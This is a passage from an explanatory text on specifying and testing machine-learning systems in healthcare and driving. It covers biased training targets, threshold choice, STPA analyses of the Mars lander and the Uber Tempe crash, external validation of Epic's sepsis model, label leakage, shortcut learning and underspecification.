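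| Training target | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are respectable by the usual measures of accuracy, and none of the first three columns varies by more than 4.4 percentage points. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles across the models, and a developer who compared them only on accuracy would have had little reason to notice this difference.

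The study's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. Among patients above the 97th percentile, the researchers replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below that threshold, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known when a score is calculated, and it never moved a sick White patient up from below the threshold. The 46.5% therefore shows how large the disparity was, and a developer who changes the target should expect a share closer to the 26.7% in the table.

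Doctors made the final decision on many admissions to the programme, but this did not correct the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in Obermeyer and colleagues' test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

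The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is good evidence that a new target can remove most of the disparity without new inputs or a new training method, though it does not show that patients became healthier.

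The new target is also a proxy. A chronic condition enters the record only after somebody diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may appear healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this concern with laboratory and clinic measurements, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme remains untested in all three models. To test it, a hospital would need to compare similar patients with and without the extra help.

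### What each error costs

A good target still leaves open how high the score has to be before anyone acts. Let p be the probability that a patient has sepsis, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the nurse acts, the hospital pays for a false alarm whenever the patient turns out not to have sepsis, which costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. If the nurse does nothing, the average cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

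p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the nurse should act when the predicted risk is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A threshold of 50% is right only if both errors are equally bad.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a low threshold caught 16 of the 20 with sepsis and raised 98 false alarms. Suppose a higher threshold catches 12 and raises 30 false alarms. If a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, the total harm, counted in false alarms, is 98 + 4 × 20 = 178 at the low threshold and 30 + 8 × 20 = 190 at the high one, so the low threshold is slightly better. If a missed case is as bad as 5 false alarms, the totals are 118 and 70, and the high threshold is much better. More data on the score's accuracy would not settle which threshold to use, because the choice also depends on how bad each error is. The hospital has to make that judgment, and a supplier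 who delivers a product with a preset threshold has made it for the hospital.

The harm counted for a missed case should include only what an alert could have prevented. A patient whom a doctor is already treating loses little if the software gives no alert. The formula also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although the hundredth in a shift may do more harm than the first, because by then the staff have stopped responding. If a programme has room for only 3% of patients, it cannot admit everyone above the calculated threshold, so the score must rank patients correctly.

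The formula works only with calibrated scores. A score is calibrated if, among patients who receive a score of 5%, about 5 in 100 have sepsis. The AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a fault halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 4.8% would catch only patients whose real risk was above 9.5%. Calibration is also specific to an outcome. The care programme's scores were well calibrated for costs but badly calibrated for illness, so an operator should check calibration against the outcome people care about as well as the training target.

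How bad each error is, compared with the burden of a doctor's review, can also determine when the system should abstain. Suppose a review is half as bad as a false alarm, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the doctor always gets the answer right. Review is then the best option for every patient with a risk between 2.5% and 50%. It is better to do nothing below this range and to act at once above it. But this rule triggers a review only when the score falls within the range. A model that has never processed a child's data may give a child a score of 1%, which may be badly wrong. The specification therefore also needs conditions for abstaining that software can check without using the score, such as the patient's age, a missing blood test or a blurred image.

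### Looking for omitted cases

A system can cause an accident even when every part of it works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft touched the ground. Sensors on the landing legs reported touchdown, but they also gave false signals while the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, possibly because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. Its programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. According to the handbook, the software then shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

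Traditional hazard analysis mostly looks for parts that may fail and combines the probabilities of those failures. This works for a corroding tank but not for the lander, because none of its parts had broken. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe interactions as well as failures, and it has four steps.

The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, describes a hazard as a state of the system that comes before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. They then derive a safety constraint from each hazard. For the lander, the constraint is that the engines must keep running until the craft is on the ground.

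The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram that shows which people and software give commands, who or what receives them, and what feedback comes back.

Next, for each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

Finally, they look for causes. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the lander's crash through the control loop. Vibration in the legs produced a touchdown signal, so the controller's process model, its internal picture of the situation, showed the craft on the ground. The controller then disabled the thrusters in mid-air. Thomas's earlier course, *STPA Introduction* (2020), lists causes the method can find, including flawed assumptions, missing requirements, human error and interactions between systems.

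### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the car's data second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

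| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
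| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator; plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

In an STPA of this car, the loss would be a death or injury on the road, and the hazard would be a collision course with a person. The constraint would be that the car must brake for or steer away from anyone who may enter its path, wherever they cross. The control structure has at least three levels. The driving software controls the brakes and steering and receives data from the sensors. The operator can override the software and gets feedback from alerts and the view through the windscreen. The company directs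 the operators and can check on them through a camera inside the car.

One unsafe command is failing to slow down for a person who crosses away from a crosswalk. The software predicted paths partly from an assumed goal, such as travelling along a lane. It assumed no goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking. The software could still have predicted the path of the woman crossing the road from her observed speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so although she walked steadily across the road, she kept reappearing in the data as a new object, often a stationary one.

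Another unsafe command is braking too late. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms would otherwise have caused violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software braked to the permitted maximum only if this could still prevent the collision. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, which the NTSB found increased the risk of testing on public roads.

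The one-second delay was effectively a decision to limit false alarms and rely on the operator to prevent the misses. But removing the delay alone would have helped little. With deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation gives an impact at about 35 mph instead of 39. The car had to start braking earlier, and to do that the software needed to predict her path better.

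The operator also failed to take over in time. She was looking down, towards her phone, until about one second before impact. The software gave her no alert when it began to suppress braking. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

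Uber's design switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo had two reasons for this: the two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. These figures are optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest how much protection Uber had removed without fully replacing it.

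Uber's staff knew before the Tempe crash that the company's test vehicles would meet jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and the company's training course used motorised dummies to simulate them. The omitted case is easy to find once an analyst knows how the accident happened, but an analysis that included the operators would have had a good chance of finding it beforehand.

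Uber changed the specification after the crash. The software can now assume that a pedestrian intends to cross outside a crosswalk, it keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, and it no longer holds back the brakes. Volvo's system also stays on. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, newer software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation shows that the changes address the crash that prompted them, but it provides little evidence about other cases the specification may omit.

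### The limits of STPA

Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. But Leveson and Thomas helped develop the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. The lander and the Tempe crash are good reasons to use STPA alongside older methods, but they do not show that it finds everything.

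*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for finding causes. Its aims include helping newcomers who get stuck and giving reviewers a way to find gaps in a list of scenarios. Ordinary STPA evidently leaves both problems partly unsolved. Analysts can only ask about commands and feedback that appear in their diagram.

STPA also does not estimate how often something will happen. It can establish that a car is dangerous if its software fails to recognise a pedestrian, but only tests on images can show whether this happens once in a hundred encounters or once in a million. The diagram also cannot show which patterns a network has learned, so an analyst cannot use it to distinguish a classifier that recognises people from one that recognises crosswalks.

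In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) add questions about typical AI problems to the method. They stress that hazards can arise even when each AI component works exactly as trained, as happened with the cost score. So far they have considered only the operating phase of a simple control loop, but the mistake in the care programme happened earlier, when somebody chose the training target. An analyst who starts with the finished product may never question that choice.

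### Testing a specification before there is a model

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA while a system is still a concept, because changes are cheap then, and repeating it as the design becomes more detailed. The other parts of a specification also allow early tests.

A developer can test the target by assuming that the model will predict it perfectly. If a perfect model would select the wrong people, better training will not help. With past records, the test only requires ranking people by what happened. In the care programme, the developer would have ranked past patients by their real costs and then checked how ill the selected patients were. The $1,801 gap between equally ill patients was visible in the records without any algorithm.

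The hospital can test how it has weighed false alerts against missed cases by talking to the people who will be affected, preferably before it pays for the software. A threshold of 4.8% means that 20 of every 21 alerts for patients right at the threshold are false. If the nurses say they would soon ignore such alerts, the hospital has to reconsider the weighting or choose a less demanding response to an alert, such as repeating a blood pressure measurement.

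To test the wording, several experts can apply the specification independently to the same written cases. Where they disagree, there is no agreed answer for the software to give. The cases should include awkward ones that practitioners remember. Before the tests in Tempe, for example, it would have been good to ask whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and what the car should do if the software can't tell.

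### Why the list of cases is never complete

Most specifications, unlike the rules of tic-tac-toe, cannot cover every case, because they depend on concepts that nobody can define exactly and apply in more situations than anyone can list. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that there is no single precise way to measure health. A driving specification with just 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness or roadworks, has to cover 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million, not counting any conditions its writers did not foresee.

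Even a yes-or-no question can be hard to specify. An aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it down after landing, must not operate in the air, so software has to determine whether the aircraft has landed, partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they are spinning. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway on which the wheels slid over the water. The software did not register the landing, so the pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The lander's software made the opposite error and registered a landing too early. Engineers who relax the conditions to prevent missed landings make premature detection more likely.

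New surroundings can also make a sensible rule harmful. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. This worked until customers took the cars on ferries. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

Since no list will cover everything, the specification also has to state what the system does when nothing on the list fits. By default, Uber's software treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Slowing down for every unknown object would have been safer for the woman in Tempe, but a car that did so might brake for drifting plastic bags and be hit from behind. Choosing a default therefore requires weighing possible harms against each other, as choosing a threshold does, except that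 nobody can estimate the probabilities of unforeseen cases.

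## Testing on data the system has not seen

Once the specification defines the target and how serious each error is, developers can measure how often a model gets the target right. They set some records aside before training and later compare the model's answers with the labels on these held-out records. They can't use the training records because training has fitted the weights to them, including to patterns that arose by chance. A model with enough weights could reproduce every training label and still be useless for new patients.

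### What a held-out test proves

If a developer picks the test patients at random from a hospital database, the model's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error for everyone the database represents. The estimate gets more precise as the number of test patients grows. This is true of any model, however complicated, even if the developer doesn't understand how it works.

The estimate is unreliable if the test records have influenced the model. This can easily happen when some patients have more than one hospital stay. The 31,951 stays in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*, the study of Epic's second version at Tufts Medicine, came from only 25,760 people. A developer who splits such records by stay will test the model partly on people it was trained on, so the split has to be by patient. Test records can also influence the model indirectly, through the choice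 of which version to keep. If a developer trains 50 versions and keeps the one with the best test result, its lead over the others is partly luck. The developer then needs records that were not used in that choice to get an unbiased estimate.

The estimate also applies only to patients like those in the test. Suppose a score misses 10% of sepsis cases that begin in the emergency department and 50% of those that begin on a ward. If nine in ten test cases began in the emergency department, the test will show

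0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14% missed

A hospital where half the cases begin on wards will miss 30% of its cases, even though the score works as well as before for each type of patient.

Finally, the test has to use only what people will know when they make the decision. A hospital record completed at discharge contains much that nobody knew on the day the patient was admitted.

### The order of the tests

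Each of the following tests drops an assumption that the random hold-out makes.

1. Random hold-out. This shows whether the model has learned anything beyond chance patterns. If it fails here, there is no point in going on.
2. A later period. The developer trains on records up to a certain date and tests on later ones. Laboratories, coding rules and patients all change, and sometimes suddenly, as when sepsis alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe such a test at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The group trained Epic's second version on its patients from early 2023 and tested it on those from March to August 2024. The test was silent, meaning that the software calculated scores but clinicians did not see them.
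3. Other sites. Researchers call this external validation. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, took a model trained on American intensive-care records and applied it to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out American patients and 0.67 in Berlin.
4. Subgroups. The tester repeats the analysis for each age group, ward and type of patient, because a good average can hide a bad result.
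5. Only the information available at the time of the decision. The tester discards every prediction made after the moment when it could have helped.

The list starts with the tests that need the least new data, but the last test needs only reliable time stamps. A developer who has them should therefore apply the same cut-off in the other four tests.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis score on about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, so both the place and the period were new. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the federal surveillance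 criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

The AUROC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the score raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation reports that this number would be 109 if staff re-examined a patient each time the score exceeded the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

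In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and had dated its onset by the doctor's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Singh disagrees with Epic's definition but does not think its analysis was wrong. Because the hospital, the years and the definition of sepsis all changed, the fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63 does not measure only how badly the model transfers to another hospital.

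Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before real use. It also said that their low threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward staff would need a higher one. The point about the threshold is fair, since a higher one would have produced fewer alerts. But it would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

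Epic had a better argument about the 183 patients whom the score flagged and whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. It said that in real use the score would probably have identified these patients, who might otherwise have been missed. But 40% of the 1,709 patients the score missed, or about 680, did not get timely antibiotics either. The score flagged roughly one in five of the patients who did not get antibiotics in time, and it flagged 38 hospital stays for each one it caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the hospital's specification weighs missed patients against extra alerts.

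The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. On its website, Epic (2021) described another independent study that found faster antibiotics and better outcomes. These results are compatible with an AUROC of 0.63, because a score that ranks patients poorly could still help if its alerts make staff check on people more often. The results are evidence about the alerts and the staff's response together, and they do not show that the score can predict who will develop sepsis.

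Michigan was also a difficult place for the score. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison covering nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. The score's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Testing a score at one external hospital is therefore not enough to show how it will do at another.

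### Predictions made after doctors had acted

Wong and colleagues' test did not show whether the score's remaining accuracy was useful to doctors. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined this with 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They recorded when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all of which suggest that somebody already suspects sepsis. They then took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time and repeated this with earlier and earlier cut-offs.

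| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Also before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Also before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) | 0.55 |
| Also before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Also before the first test order (lactate or blood culture) | 0.49 |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

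At the last cut-off, the score flagged 20% of sepsis cases, and 5% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so picking patients at random would have worked about as well.

Late predictions look so good because of what researchers call label leakage, where the inputs contain information that exists only because somebody already suspects the answer. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 pm and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2:20 the software recalculates the score, with the antibiotics now among its inputs, and the score rises from 4 to 9. At 2:55 the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that counts every score before 2:55 records a correct warning 35 minutes ahead, even though the doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before that warning. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the four orders came before the patient met the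 criteria.

Leakage probably explains only part of the drop, because records also contain less data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record when clinicians first acted and 79 when the patients met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic score's fell by 0.15, so much of the drop may come from having less data. The Epic score's larger drop fits the suspicion that it relied on what doctors were doing.

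The test is also difficult for any early-warning system because it includes patients whose doctors recognised sepsis almost immediately. A hospital mainly needs help with patients its doctors would have missed, and past records do not readily identify them. The widely used Sepsis-3 definition adds to this problem. As researchers apply it to hospital records, it requires both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient who was never treated for an infection cannot count as a case. A test that uses these labels cannot show whether the software would have found that patient.

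### The second version at four health systems

Epic has since replaced the model. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic says that an unfavourable study of the old version does not reflect the new one, and that hospitals using the new version have had more timely alerts and fewer false positives. Becker's Hospital Review also reports that Epic changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. The new version adds up the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on data from their own patients.

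The main independent check is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026. Each of its four health systems had tuned the model to its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
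| AUROC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

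The new version improves on the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 when run silently on the same patients. Results from outside hospitals also supported Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86. Its AUROC hardly falls when the researchers count only scores from before clinicians acted, so it seems to depend much less on clinicians' orders than the old version did.

The thresholds vary more than the AUROCs. Michigan had to lower its threshold to 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The researchers suggest that the score is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is harder to predict. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large specialist hospitals, where patients are sicker and stay longer.

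These figures leave out some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital has to treat these patients too, and if they count as misses, the score caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

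The alerts were also live during the study. An alert may have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so some alerts may have been counted as correct because doctors acted on them. The researchers consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. A silent test avoids this problem, but the four health systems relied on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

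### Counting predictions as staff receive them

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* attributes much of the gap between its AUROCs of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction to how the per-stay analysis selects scores. That analysis uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. If the software raised false alarms for a patient on Monday and the patient developed sepsis on Thursday, the analysis leaves out Monday's alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which gives the software less time to raise false alarms about them.

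Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When the Tufts researchers simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC per prediction fell further, to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced the software just before some patients became septic. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the software with muting on.

The definition of sepsis also affects how well a system appears to perform. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores from 198,494 patient encounters with three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 for the definition behind hospital quality reports, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the one used in public-health surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A supplier who quotes a single AUROC should say which definition it refers to, and a hospital should ask for the AUROC under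 the definition that best matches the patients it wants to find.

### Subgroups

Dutta and colleagues' results also show how an average can mislead. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 across all patients but 0.75 among those admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the cases. About two thirds of all patients had been sent home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. The AUROC compares pairs made up of one patient with sepsis and one without, so in most pairs the patient without sepsis was well enough to go home. Doctors rarely need help telling those two apart. Identifying sepsis among admitted patients is harder, and the score is much worse at it.

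Age matters in a different way. In the Tufts data, with the threshold at 25, the score had these results:

| Age | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Cases caught | Patients without sepsis flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 1% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 9% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 32% |

The youngest patients have the best AUROC, yet the score misses almost two thirds of their sepsis cases. It ranks young patients well, but most of those with sepsis fall below a threshold that suits older people. Reporting only the AUROC for each subgroup would have made young patients look the best served. Testers should therefore also report misses and false alarms at the threshold the hospital will use. The figures for the youngest group are uncertain because they are based on only 54 cases.

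The four-site study found no age, sex, racial or ethnic group for which the score performed much better or worse than expected from the group's sepsis rate. This is reassuring, but the study used the same criteria to label sepsis in every group. If doctors are slower to order cultures and antibiotics for some groups, the labels will miss some of those groups' cases, and the comparison will not reveal this. The care programme's cost score also nearly passed such a test, as long as the auditors compared it with costs.

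### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported excellent accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined why. Developers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another, so a network could get the right answer by recognising which collection an image came from. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the test data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere.

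A random hold-out cannot reveal such a shortcut, because the held-out images come from the same two collections as the training images. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks this way. The networks were almost perfect on held-out images, but their AUROC fell to roughly 0.7–0.8 on images from other hospitals.

The drop revealed a problem but not its cause, so the researchers first calculated which pixels had most influenced each answer. Besides the lungs, these included the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained a second network to alter negative X-rays so that the classifier would label them positive, and examined the changes. Finally, they edited the suspicious features themselves, for instance by swapping the letters between two images, and measured how the classifier's output changed.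 These edits provide the strongest evidence because they change the answer without changing the lungs. The researchers also warned that an external test can miss a shortcut if the new hospital's images contain the same one.

Models trained on hospital records can also learn shortcuts. With each measurement, Do and colleagues' model received a marker showing whether the value was missing. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so the pattern of missing values carries information. But ordering habits differ between hospitals, and Do and colleagues note that the markers may encode the practices of one site. This could explain part of the fall from 0.84 to 0.67 in Berlin. Another part may come from the labels, because the Berlin records had no microbiology results and the researchers had to infer infections from at least three days of antibiotics. A developer could check for this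 shortcut by training a model on the missing-value markers alone. If that model predicts sepsis well at the hospital where it was trained but badly elsewhere, the full model may also be relying on local ordering habits.

The 2026 studies show that performance still sometimes drops sharply from one test set to another, but they all concern sepsis, so they can't show how often other narrow systems fail in this way. They also show how slowly hospitals act on such findings. According to the four-site study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's score in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

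### Equal test scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes a related problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a score has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the patient's lactate is high, and the second, x₂, is 1 if a nurse has asked for an urgent review. At the hospital that supplied the data, a high lactate always leads to a review, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The score is

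s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If the best fit requires a score of 3 for patients with high lactate, any weights that add up to 3 will do. One training run might end with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, and another with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 3. Both models get identical held-out results because the two inputs are also equal in the held-out data. At a hospital where nurses do not request reviews, x₂ is always 0. The first model still gives a patient with high lactate a score of 3, but the second gives 0.

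Developers start training a large network from random weights, so chance can decide which of many such solutions training reaches. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in this random start. The classifiers' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary held-out images but varied much more on deliberately degraded images, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found similar differences among models for medical images and among models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records.

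Developers can address this by training the same model several times with different random starts and running every version through the later tests in the list. If ten versions have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.86 on held-out patients but between 0.65 and 0.80 at another hospital, the training data do not determine how the model behaves at that hospital. The developer can then add data from more varied hospitals, remove the inputs on which the versions disagree, or choose the version that does best at the other hospital. Choosing a version this way means the final test needs a new hospital, because results from the other one influenced the choice.

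A hospital that buys a finished model has only one version, so it cannot compare training runs itself, but it can ask the supplier for the results of other runs. A hospital that trains the model locally, as Mass General Brigham did, can repeat the training with new random starts. Hospitals that train the same product locally end up with different models, so a good result at one is weak evidence that the product will work well at another.

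### Which test reveals which failure

| Failure | Test that reveals it | What the result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The model has fitted chance patterns | Random hold-out, split by patient | Good on training records, much worse on held-out ones |
| Patients or practices have changed | A later period | Results get worse for records after the training period |
| The model depends on one hospital's patients or habits | External validation at several sites | AUROC of 0.84 at home and 0.67 in Berlin |
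| A threshold does not transfer | Misses and false alarms at each site | Catching 60% of cases takes a threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another |
| Later information has leaked into the inputs | Only scores from before clinicians acted | AUROC falls from 0.87 to 0.47 as the cut-off moves earlier |
| The analysis hides repeated false alarms | Every prediction counted separately, with muting as in use | AUROC of 0.86 per stay, 0.62 per prediction and 0.53 with muting |
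| The result depends on the definition | The same scores against several definitions | AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 for one set of scores |
| A good average hides a weak group | Subgroups, with misses at the actual threshold | AUROC of 0.89 overall and 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department |
| The model relies on a shortcut | External validation, then edits to the suspected feature | The answer changes when only the letters on an X-ray change |
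| Training is underspecified | Several training runs, compared on outside data | Nearly equal held-out results, widely different results elsewhere |

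## Searching for failures and proving their absence

In a held-out test, each kind of input appears about as often as it does in use, so the test mostly measures how well a system handles common inputs. If a classifier fails on one input in 100,000, a test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. A tester who finds no failures among n random inputs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at that confidence therefore takes about three million labelled inputs with no failures.

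Testers can search for inputs on which the system fails instead of sampling inputs at random. A search can find failures in an afternoon that random sampling would miss for years, but it usually can't show how common they are. If a search produces 50 failures in 200 attempts, that doesn't mean the failure rate in use is 25%, because the search targeted difficult inputs.

### Changes that should not matter

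Labels can be expensive or disputed. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for them by comparing the system's answers to two related inputs.

1. The tester writes down a relation that should hold between the two answers. For example, entering a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius must not change a patient's score.
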